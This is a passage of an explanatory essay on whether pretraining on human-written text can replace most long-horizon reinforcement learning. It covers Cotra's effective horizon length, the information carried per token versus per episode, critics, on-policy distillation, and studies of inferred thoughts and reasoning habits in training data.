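# Pretraining on human-generated data as a substitute for long-horizon reinforcement learning

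## The cost of learning long tasks and the proposed way around it

Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. A later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well each attempt scores. Reinforcement learning takes more computation as tasks get longer, because a program that takes a week to write produces only one score per week of work. Since at least 2020, some AI forecasters have argued that developers can avoid most of this computation. They reason that people have left plenty of records of how they do long tasks, so a model can learn the skill from those records and will need only a little trial and error afterwards.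 If they are right, capable AI needs far less computation than the length of the tasks suggests, and could arrive sooner.

### Two ways to learn a week's work

Adding subscriptions to an online shop might take one software engineer a week. She reads the existing code, sketches a design, and builds half of it. On Wednesday she discovers that customers who switch plans would be charged twice, so she redesigns the feature and tests it, and on Friday it either works or doesn't.

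A model could learn this job from end results. It gets the brief and the code, and it acts: it opens a file, types a line, runs a command. The rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is the policy, which here is the neural network itself. One complete attempt, from the brief to the final test, is an episode. When the only feedback is a score at the end for whether the task succeeded, that score is an outcome reward. Training then makes the actions in successful episodes more likely and those in failed episodes less likely. In a simple version, each episode changes the network in the direction

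Σₜ R · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ, the symbol ∇ picks out the change in the network that would raise that probability, and R is the reward, counted as above or below the average result. The same R multiplies every step. Wednesday's discovery gets exactly as much credit as a pointless detour on Tuesday. Over many episodes the two come apart, since detours turn up in failures about as often as in successes, but many episodes means many weeks of work. A computer can get through a "week" much faster than a person can, though it still has to do all the computing.

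Suppose somebody recorded every keypress, command and edit in the engineer's week. This record is called an action trace, and training a policy to predict her next action from the situation she was in is called behaviour cloning. Training changes the network in the direction Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where aₜ is now what the engineer did. The formula no longer includes the reward, because the record supplies the answer at every step and training doesn't have to wait until Friday for a result. Next-token prediction does the same with text. A token is the unit a language model reads and predicts, about three quarters of an English word. The network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next.

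Cloning requires a record of someone doing the task, and it teaches the policy to copy whatever that person did, including mistakes such as bugs in code. Developers can therefore combine the methods by using the cloned policy, then called a behavioural prior, as the starting point for reinforcement learning. The argument about pretraining rests mostly on a prediction about how much reinforcement learning the prior can replace.

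### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quantified the burden of waiting for results in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In her main approach, she assumed a model with somewhat more computing power than a human brain and estimated how much data it would need. To do this, she had to decide what counts as one piece of data.

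Her answer was a quantity she named effective horizon length. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her report's definition of it as "how much data the model must process (on average)" before one can tell, with a chosen level of confidence, "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance". A perturbation is a small change to the network.

The unit is the subjective second, which measures the model's experience at roughly human speed, regardless of how fast the hardware runs. Cotra converts the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into about 3,000 subjective years of reading.

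When Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, interviewed her about the report, she gave four examples of a single data point. A language model predicts one word and is scored on the prediction. A StarCraft program plays a ten-minute game, and the feedback is whether it won. A student spends an hour on a college-level maths problem, then checks the answer in the back of the textbook. An animal lives for some years, and the feedback is whether it reproduced.

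The formula that follows is simple. Let P be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and suppose that training takes KP samples, where K is a constant. If each sample lasts H subjective seconds, training takes HKP subjective seconds of data. Multiply by F, the computation the model performs per subjective second, and the result is the cost of training. Cotra's full version has one refinement, an exponent on model size, since data needs may not grow in strict proportion to it:

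training computation = F × H × KP^α

She works through the example of a model that can master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, assuming this takes an hour of play, so H is 3,600. The model has 3 billion parameters and uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second (a FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation), with K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. It then needs about 65 billion hour-long data points, and training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at a price she considered optimistic for 2020. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but the total fits 3 billion parameters.) With a horizon of one second, the same model would cost about $60,000 to train.

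For transformative AI she thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, and called horizon length her "biggest source of uncertainty". She split the possibilities into three ranges:

| Range | Horizon in subjective seconds | Median horizon | Median training cost | Data points of that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 (about 17 minutes) | 32 seconds | ~10³¹ FLOP | a predicted word; a ten-minute StarCraft game |
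| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million (about 1.7 weeks) | 8.8 hours | ~3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | an hour-long textbook problem; a 40-hour software project |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion (about 32 years) | 1 year | ~10³⁸ FLOP | an animal's lifetime |

The printed report starts the long range at 8.8 hours. This looks like a slip, because she describes the three ranges as equally wide on a logarithmic scale and gives the long one a median of a year. The software project is an addition to her examples. It lasts 40 hours, or 144,000 seconds, so a model learning it purely from Friday's verdict would need 144,000 times as much data as a model of the same size learning something with a one-second horizon.

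A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more data and computation. Her rounded medians rise faster than that, by a factor of roughly 3,000 from one range to the next, so the estimated computation needed for transformative AI grows about ten million times between the short and the long range, even though the model is no bigger or more capable. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, explains the problem more simply. Networks learn well from a billion examples, and a company can easily supply a billion next-token predictions, but a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play.

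Filan asked Cotra whether this was just another name for noisy feedback, and she thought the two were related but distinct. An image classifier given feedback on only a random half of its guesses would need more images, but it could process them all at once because no guess depends on the one before. Making coffee, by contrast, requires walking to the kitchen, putting on the pot, waiting and pouring, in that order. The feedback at the end can be perfectly clear, but it can't come until those steps are done.

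Rewarding progress along the way, such as reaching the kitchen, can shorten the wait for feedback. In software engineering, automated tests can serve as a proxy for success, and they could score the subscription project on Tuesday. But the tests might miss the double charge, and the model would then be rewarded early for faulty code.

Cotra treated horizon separately from noise because she was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as past ones, but not that they would be as short. She told Filan that the settings of game-playing systems in 2015 implied a horizon of about seven seconds, and that by 2020 the figure for Dota and StarCraft was five to ten minutes. Even horizons of that length required a lot of training. By Cotra's count, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players typically train for a few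 years.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later forum post, gives better than even odds that the number of data points grows in proportion to model size, but argues that the horizon-length multiplier is hard to determine. Researchers can measure it by fitting trends on the task or estimate it by reasoning about the nature of the task. Nobody could measure it for a task that no model could yet perform, so Cotra had to rely on reasoning. Her formula is best read as an estimate of how much training long feedback loops would require if nothing shortened them.

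The similar phrase "time horizon" has since become common with a different meaning. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports time horizons for finished models. As David Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Cotra's term concerns the feedback a model needs in training. If the argument for pretraining is right, the two numbers will be far apart, because a model trained almost entirely on one-second data points will be able to do tasks that take people hours or weeks.

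### The argument

Cotra lists ways a model might learn long tasks without long feedback loops. One is imitation, in which a short-horizon model learns to produce behaviour that is hard to distinguish from transcripts of human experts. In her example, a customer service model is trained on internet text, then on transcripts of recorded calls, and finally with reinforcement learning on ratings of its answers. The horizon would be at most the length of a call. She guesses that it would be much shorter, because much of the work is learning to write sensible English, where the horizon is closer to one token.

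The same report gives the general form of the argument as one of three views she had heard about training that mixes short and long horizons. On this view, almost all the difficulty and expense is in learning to predict what comes next. The concepts a model learns this way carry over to other skills, so it reaches human level with ["very little additional fine-tuning"](#). She doesn't say whose view it was.

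 The AI Futures Project knows of no earlier discussion of horizons in the literature, so Cotra's report of July 2020 is probably where the argument entered quantitative forecasting. She and others later put figures on the saving. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Predicting the next token or action gives a model feedback at every step.
2. Human text and action records contain the process by which people do long tasks.
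3. A model that learns this process step by step becomes competent at the whole task.
4. A model with that competence needs little reinforcement learning.

Conclusion: developers can avoid most of the cost of learning long tasks by trial and error.

Prediction gives feedback at every step almost by definition, but a model may learn a lot or a little from each step. The argument's other claims are empirical, and any one of them could be false even if the rest are true. The record would be missing Wednesday's discovery, for example, if the engineer saved only her finished code. Even with a complete record, a model might predict nearly all her actions correctly and still go wrong at some point during a week of work.

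The argument also depends heavily on the word "little" in the fourth premise. In Cotra's toy calculation for mixed training, N data points of one step each and M data points of 10,000 steps might give an effective horizon of something like the average, (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M). For the week-long project, if one data point in a million is a full 144,000-second episode and the others last a second, the average horizon is about 1.14 seconds, and the long episodes hardly matter. If one in a hundred is a full episode, the average is about 1,440 seconds, which is already outside the short range, and most of the training compute would go to reinforcement learning even though 99% of the data points are prediction.

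The main rival view that Cotra reports starts from that larger share. It holds that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must go to long-horizon behaviour, above all to learning complex new skills efficiently over subjective months or years. Natural selection may have shaped that ability in people, with feedback about once a generation. On another view, the amount of data shrinks steadily as horizons lengthen, because short skills transfer in part to longer ones. The effective horizon then depends heavily on how fast the amount shrinks. It is 15 subjective minutes if each timescale takes 80% of the data left over by the shorter ones, and 4.4 years if each takes 20%. Cotra leaned towards the main rival view when she began, but finished "very uncertain" which view was right.

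The counterargument to the four premises is that a model cannot learn skills by imitation if the demonstrations lack them. The model would still have to use trial and error, over the full length of the task, to learn anything people never did or never recorded.

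## How much a model learns from one token and from one episode

The first premise helps the argument only if feedback at every step teaches a model much more per unit of computation than a single score at the end of a long attempt. Researchers have compared the two by how noisy the training updates are and by how many bits of information each kind of feedback can carry. Prediction gives much less noisy updates and can carry far more bits, but it is less clear how much of what it teaches helps a model finish a week-long task.

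### A target for each token, one score for the whole attempt

Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is reading "the customer asked for a refund" and has got as far as the last word. If it gave "refund" a probability of 20%, training raises the score of "refund" in proportion to the missing 80% and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability that token had. The push on the score of token i is

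1[i = target] − π(i)

where the first term is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Training applies a push like this at every position, always towards something a person wrote, whether or not the model would ever have come up with it. A document of 100,000 tokens supplies 100,000 targets, and the hardware can work on them in parallel because the text already exists.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate the 100,000 tokens itself, one after another, which is slower. The push has the same form, but its target is the token the model sampled, and the algorithm multiplies every push by R, the single result for the whole episode.

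Perhaps only one of those choices decided the outcome. Each of the others adds random noise to the update, so the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the contribution of the decisive choice stays the same size. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, derives this result under stated assumptions. If episodes get ten times longer, a developer has to average about ten times as many of them to keep the update equally free of noise.

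Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the idea on a task whose delay they could adjust. A network labels handwritten digits and gets its reward immediately, so the algorithm only needs to credit each reward to the label just given. They made it credit earlier labels too, and used a setting h, from 1 to 256, to control how far back the credit went. Their theory predicted that the number of samples needed would be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. The number needed to reach 99% accuracy matched this prediction closely, though less well for short horizons and large networks.

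This is decent evidence for the multiplier in Cotra's formula, at least once h is large enough to make the fixed part negligible. But the digits are independent of one another, so a mistake doesn't affect later steps and the network never has to explore. The networks were also trained from scratch.

In most long work, mistakes do spoil later steps. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, works out the opposite extreme, a chain of forks at which one wrong turn means failure and only reaching the end earns a reward. Say the model has just chosen correctly at one fork. Let p be how often it makes that choice and P the chance that it gets every remaining fork right. To estimate from final results how much the choice helped, with a signal as large as the noise, takes about

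n ≈ 1 / [(1 − p)² P]

attempts. If the model is right 90% of the time at each fork and has 50 still to go, that comes to about 19,000 attempts. With 100 to go it is 3.8 million. The cost grows exponentially because P does the shrinking.

Real projects fall somewhere between the digits example and the chain example, since an engineer who makes a mistake can usually notice it and go back. Cotra's penalty rises in proportion to the horizon, which fits tasks where mistakes are easy to correct but would be far too small for tasks where they are not.

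### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a token has four equally likely candidates, a model that is shown the right one gains 2 bits. A model that guesses and learns only whether the guess was right gains 0.81 bits on average, because a wrong guess still leaves three candidates. The gap widens quickly with the number of candidates. For an untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens, being shown the answer gives 16.6 bits, while learning whether a guess was right gives 0.00018 bits on average.

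The same sum works for a whole episode. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.5 this is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.011 bits. A success at those odds would be worth nearly 10 bits, but it turns up once in a thousand attempts, and each of the 999 failures is worth about 0.0014 bits, since failure was what anyone would have expected. For episodes of 100,000 tokens, the formula gives:

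| Success rate | Most information per episode | Tokens the model must generate per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 100,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 213,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 1.2 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 8.8 million |

The function is symmetric, so a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time also gets 0.011 bits per attempt. This is a problem for developers trying to make a mostly reliable model very reliable.

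The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, estimates how much a model learns from both kinds of training. Ord starts from the same ceiling of about 16 bits per token. The figure drops to about 11 once a model knows which tokens are common, and he thinks it is nearer 3 for most of pretraining. As a check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, so the network has room for about 3 bits per token.

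For reinforcement learning, he uses the model DeepSeek-R1, which spent 12,000 to 23,000 tokens reasoning about each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One verdict per problem provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, he guesses that a model writes a million tokens, so a verdict provides less than 1 bit per million. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Dividing his 3 bits per token by his two reinforcement learning figures gives 30,000 and 3 million, so his stated range is cautious.

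The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made a similar comparison in 2025. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post replying to Ord and Patel, endorses Patel's point that pretraining must first bring a model to a respectable success rate. Ord's figures assume a success rate of 50%, at which an episode is most informative, so the low information per token in his figures comes from the episode's length. A low success rate, which is Patel's concern, reduces the information further, and the two effects multiply. Over 100,000 tokens, pretraining at 3 bits per token provides 300,000 times as much information as an episode with a 50% success rate, and about 26 million times as much as one with a success rate of one in a thousand.

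*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) tests the estimate that reinforcement learning delivers about one bit per episode. LoRA leaves a network's original parameters alone and trains a small add-on instead. If the estimate is right, even a tiny add-on should be able to hold everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. In one run the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so by that estimate it could absorb at most about 320,000 bits. Training the smallest add-on, which had 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the entire network. In training on ordinary text examples, small add-ons fell behind full training once the data exceeded their capacity. The reinforcement learning result fits the theory, but it isn't a very tight test because the add-on had nearly ten parameters for every bit.

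The limit follows from the form of a policy-gradient update, which is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends only on what the model did and can be computed without the reward, so all the update's information about success comes from the number. If the number can take B values, it carries at most log₂B bits, however large the model is. Thinking Machines also applied this limit to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through 5.3 million episodes of reinforcement learning. At one bit per episode, the rewards could carry at most 5.3 million bits in total, or about 660 kilobytes.

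### What the bits are about

A model doesn't necessarily learn anything from a token that surprises it. Pretraining reduces cross-entropy, the average surprise per token, but much of that surprise cannot be removed. Even a perfect model of English couldn't predict that the next customer in a file is called Priya. Thinking Machines puts the surprise in typical datasets at about 1 bit per token and treats this as the information needed to memorise the text, which is more than is needed to learn anything general from it.

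Pretraining would still provide more information per token than reinforcement learning unless nearly all the information in the text were noise. If 99.9% of the bits in a 100,000-token document were worthless, 100 would be left, compared with at most 1 from an episode of the same length. Ord similarly finds that models would have to learn less than 1 bit per million tokens during pretraining for it to be as inefficient as reinforcement learning on the longest current tasks.

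The objection about relevance is harder to answer with arithmetic. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a self-described speculative post, points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining practically never does. Its explanation is that the one bit from an episode is entirely about success, while most of the bits in a document concern other things and obscure the useful ones. Ord partly concedes this, acknowledging that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has little value.

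The post also offers as evidence that when developers train a model to imitate its own successful attempts, every token has a target, yet the model improves less than it does with policy gradients. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote those tokens itself and can learn almost nothing by predicting them. The only new information is which attempts succeeded, and both methods receive it. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a Qwen model trained on its own unfiltered output became worse at following instructions. A target at each step is valuable when it comes from someone who knows things the model doesn't, as the writers of human text often do.

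Both sides assign similar roles to pretraining and reinforcement learning. The post accepts that reinforcement learning could never supply enough bits to learn a language from scratch, and argues that it works by moving an already strong model a short distance in a precise direction. Ord thinks reinforcement learning makes models very good at the narrow tasks they practise, while pretraining gave them their breadth.

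This fits the argument, but learning a few bits can still take a lot of computation, because the model has to finish an episode to get each one. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes had each been 100,000 tokens long, it would have generated 530 billion tokens, more than GPT-3 was trained on.

It is unclear whether the shortage of information affects results. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Even if Ord's estimate is right, a low rate of information wouldn't be enough to explain the pattern. If the rate were low but constant, training would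 take a lot of computation at every scale, but returns wouldn't get steadily worse.

### Making rewards denser

The one-bit limit applies to a pass-or-fail score at the end of an episode. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few. A model might learn much more from each episode if the algorithm also trained it to predict how its environment will respond.

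Developers can also estimate progress by training a second network, called a critic, to predict the chance of eventual success from any situation. The change in its prediction after each action serves as an immediate score. If an action on Tuesday afternoon lowers the estimated chance of finishing the online shop's subscription feature from 60% to 30%, that action immediately gets a negative score. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that the true chance of success would be close to the best possible baseline for reducing noise. Nobody can calculate that chance for a realistic task, so developers train the critic to approximate it.

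In Li's chain of forks, a good critic keeps the amount of training needed from growing exponentially with the chain's length. The chance of finishing the chain from one fork is the chance of getting past that fork times the chance of finishing from the next, so the critic can learn the chain one fork at a time. But the critic's errors then become errors in training. Near the start of a long chain, the chance of success may be one in a million, so a critic accurate only to within a percentage point is useless there. Li predicts that critics trained on the logarithm of the chance of success will do best on long tasks, but does not test this experimentally.

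According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, critics have so far done worse with language models than a simpler method, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each result with the group's average. That average is a fixed baseline for the whole episode, but an attempt that starts with average prospects may later become nearly hopeless. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that, in a search task with many turns, the fixed baseline could fit later situations increasingly badly as the number of turns grew. In extreme cases, it made the updates noisier than having no baseline. The simpler method may therefore be weakest on the long tasks that the argument is about.

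### Learning from a teacher

*On-Policy Distillation* comes closest to a direct measurement of what dense feedback is worth. In this method a small model, the student, makes its own attempts, and a stronger model, the teacher, grades every token. The grade is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

so the student loses most where it wrote something the teacher would have considered very unlikely. In one example a student tried to do arithmetic on a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is that they melt. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it followed from what came before.

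Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already imitated a stronger model's solutions to 400,000 problems and scored 60% on AIME. It compared ways of getting to 70%. On-policy distillation took about 150 training steps. The researchers estimated that continued imitation would need about 2 million problems in total, at 9 times the computation, or 30 times if the developer also has to pay for the teacher's solutions. They were copying a result by the team behind the Qwen models, who reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 hours of on-policy distillation. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI training.)

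The comparison also gives reason to doubt the first premise. By Thinking Machines' rough estimate, imitating 2 million solutions would take about as much compute as the Qwen team's reinforcement learning. The early gains from imitation took little compute, but each further gain took more data than the last. Imitation has a target at every token, so by this stage dense feedback alone saved almost nothing. The saving came from giving the student dense feedback on its own attempts.

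In a cleaner experiment, the researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. Both runs had the same architecture, starting point and target performance. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach that performance, while the copy took fewer than 10 and used 50 to 100 times less computation. The researchers also trained a student on a single maths problem, with 5,120 graded attempts at it, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME.

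Grading every token doesn't always help, even on a model's own attempts. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) used five reasoning models as their own teachers, giving them extra information such as the solution to a problem. On long chains of reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 17% (relative).

The saving of 50 to 100 times also excludes the computation used to produce the teacher. Thinking Machines interprets reinforcement learning as mostly search, in which a model uses its computation to find working strategies by chance. Once it has found one, another model can learn it with little computation. Human records could give AI developers the same advantage on a much larger scale, since people have already done centuries of trial and error. But developers can't use a record to grade what a model does when it departs from that record, as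 they can with a teacher. Records also lack the results of any search that nobody wrote down.

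## How much of the process behind long work human text records

Most of what people publish leaves out the process by which they do long tasks, although the second premise says that human text contains it. The engineer's finished code for the online shop records a result, and a tutorial on adding subscriptions to a shop describes a method. A log of the engineer's week would record the process if it included her first design, the double charge she discovered on Wednesday and the redesign.

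A model can learn from results, tutorials and logs. But a result shows only where the work ended, and the author of a tutorial usually writes it after finding out what works. A log also shows what someone did when the plan failed, and dealing with failed plans takes up much of any job that lasts for weeks.

### Two years of work in one paper

Suppose a biologist spends two years finding out whether a certain gene helps yeast survive heat. She starts with a different gene and drops it after five months, when she realises that a contaminated strain caused the promising effect. She then wastes a spring on a faulty antibody, a molecule used to detect a particular protein. Hers also sticks to a second protein, which she discovers only because a colleague asks about a faint extra band in one of her images. Her paper reports nine of her sixty or so experiments. The introduction presents the second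 gene as the natural candidate. The methods section lists the strain, the temperatures and the antibody that worked, and the results appear in logical order rather than the order in which she got them.

A model can learn from this paper what the gene does and how to repeat nine experiments, but not what made her suspect contamination or why she gave the first gene five months rather than one or twelve. Someone running the next project would need that kind of judgement. The 51 missing experiments would also have shown how often reasonable ideas fail.

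Cotra's conversion of GPT-3's training text into years of reading gives a rough idea of how much of the process a paper leaves out. It implies about three tokens per second, so two working years, or 4,000 hours, would come to about 45 million tokens. A paper of 8,000 words has about 11,000 tokens, or one for every 4,000 or so tokens of experience. Much of that experience was waiting for yeast to grow, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

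In a 2022 update that moved her forecast towards earlier dates, Cotra contrasted programming with biology. She thought that most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is in some sense visible in the code, whereas a biology paper doesn't contain all the thinking and experimentation behind it. She also came to believe that automating AI research might be enough for a transformative impact. Much of that research is programming, so training on short horizons looked more promising to her.

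The contrast is plausible, because code has to spell out every step the computer will take and anyone can run it to see what happens. But code shows only the reasoning behind its final version. A model reading the shop's code could infer from the check that prevents a second charge that double charging is a danger, but it couldn't find the design that the engineer deleted. AI research also involves many experiments, and researchers don't publish every training run that fails, so the field has some of biology's problem.

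### Inferring the missing thoughts

A model might be able to infer the missing thoughts from the finished text. Predicting a text may take more skill than writing it did, so ordinary pretraining might already push models to make some of these inferences. Ruan, Band and colleagues tried to make them explicit in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025). They treated a text as the compressed outcome of an unwritten thought and trained a model on both together.

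They took 480 million tokens of mathematical web text and split each document into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to it, given the passages just before. The researchers then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the text and the thoughts, for 8 billion tokens in total (they repeated the data about five times). For comparison, they gave other copies of TinyLlama the raw text alone, or paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini. They tested the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

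| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh text, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Training on inferred thoughts helped more than training on nearly 17 times as much fresh text. Ordinary mathematical writing evidently leaves out something useful that a model can supply.

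It is less clear that GPT-4o-mini supplied the writers' own thinking. It is a much stronger model than TinyLlama and could simply have passed on its knowledge of mathematics. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, and they helped less, which is evidence against this explanation. But when the researchers paired the thoughts with unrelated passages, TinyLlama still scored 22.4% on MATH, so most of the gain on that test didn't depend on matching thoughts to texts. Matching mattered much more on GSM8K, where the score fell from 33.6% to 20.2% without it.

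Ruan and colleagues also had the model write thoughts for itself, after a start on 240 million tokens with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. For each passage it produced four candidates, and the algorithm picked one at random with chances proportional to

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The numerator is high for a thought that is plausible in itself and makes the passage easy to predict. The denominator is the probability that the model proposes the thought when given the passage. Dividing by it keeps the most obvious thoughts from being chosen merely because the model proposes them often. The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, used it to write better ones, and repeated the cycle. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and were higher than those of a model trained for the same amount on raw text. The process used no answer key and no reward for correct solutions.

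Mathematics is a favourable case, because the missing step between two lines of a derivation usually follows from the lines themselves. A model could similarly infer why the biologist chose her temperatures. But it cannot infer the contaminated strain, since she could have written the same paper if she had started with the right gene. Many histories lead to the same text, and the model can only pick a likely one.

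The inferred thoughts are also local, with about one for every eight sentences. Ruan and colleagues call this structure "myopic" and say it may not capture the planning behind research papers, novels and large programs. The argument about long tasks depends most on this part of the process.

### What models learn from descriptions of a method

People can often carry out a method after only reading a description of it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that language models also learn methods this way. For two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they investigated which pretraining documents had made the models' answers more likely.

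The exact way to find out would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the network's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the network's error in predicting the document. Training on the document moves the parameters in the direction −∇L, and ∇f is the direction that makes the answer more likely. H⁻¹ adjusts for how tightly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. The score is high when training on the document would make the answer more likely.

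They scored 5 million documents, each 512 tokens long, against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The factual questions were simple ones such as "What is the tallest mountain in the world?" The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared there, even when they were present elsewhere in the sample.

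A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers. The same pattern appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task. For most slope questions, several of the hundred or so most influential documents gave a procedure for calculating a slope, in formulas or code. Code was also heavily overrepresented among the influential documents for reasoning questions in general.

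Models seem to pick up procedures from documents that describe or apply them, and to apply these procedures to cases they haven't seen. If this holds for longer procedures, manuals can partly replace some of the missing logs. But one of the test questions was (7 − 4) × 7, and the researchers chose types of question that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. A sum like that doesn't require abandoning an approach halfway through. A yeast manual is more likely to explain how to test for contamination than when a week of poor results is a reason to suspect it.

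### How often writers show their mistakes

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied whether models need examples of people checking and changing their minds. They first compared two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which went through identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

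The researchers searched the models' attempts for four habits:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into parts.
- **Backward chaining:** reasoning back from the target.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama, and its gains came as verification and backtracking increased. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed the habits more often overall but still rarely backtracked.

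To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed them, and trained Llama on these before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or overtook Qwen. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so the extra length alone didn't help. Surprisingly, solutions that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so a model can apparently learn how to search from failed searches. This is encouraging for efforts to reconstruct lost work, since even an invented history might teach useful habits. It also means that training only on polished successes discards useful material.

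Gandhi and colleagues sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and used a larger Qwen model to count reasoning habits such as backtracking and verification. Both habits were infrequent, even though the collections' compilers had selected text for mathematical reasoning. The study measures process in pretraining data directly, but it relies on a model's judgement of what counts as backtracking. Mathematicians may also edit out their false starts more than other writers do, so a forum where programmers debug each other's code might record more of the process.

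The researchers then selected documents from OpenWebMath that did contain the habits. The larger Qwen model rewrote each document as a question, a train of thought and an answer. Continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text, about 6 million words, was enough for Llama to match Qwen after reinforcement learning. A control set of the same size, rewritten in the same format from documents with few of the habits, brought only limited improvement. The amount is tiny by pretraining standards, as OpenAI used 36,000 times as much text for GPT-3.

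Rarity may not undermine the second premise, provided that developers find the right documents and present them clearly. But the habits in this experiment are very general. A model may learn to check its work from a few million words, but the biologist also had to know that a faint second band could mean a bad antibody, which she or a model could have learned only from text about antibodies.

### Joining fragments

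No single document needs to record the biologist's two years if other people have written down similar parts of their own projects. A supplier's manual might describe how a bad antibody behaves, and a forum post might describe how someone dealt with one. A model could then try to combine these accounts.

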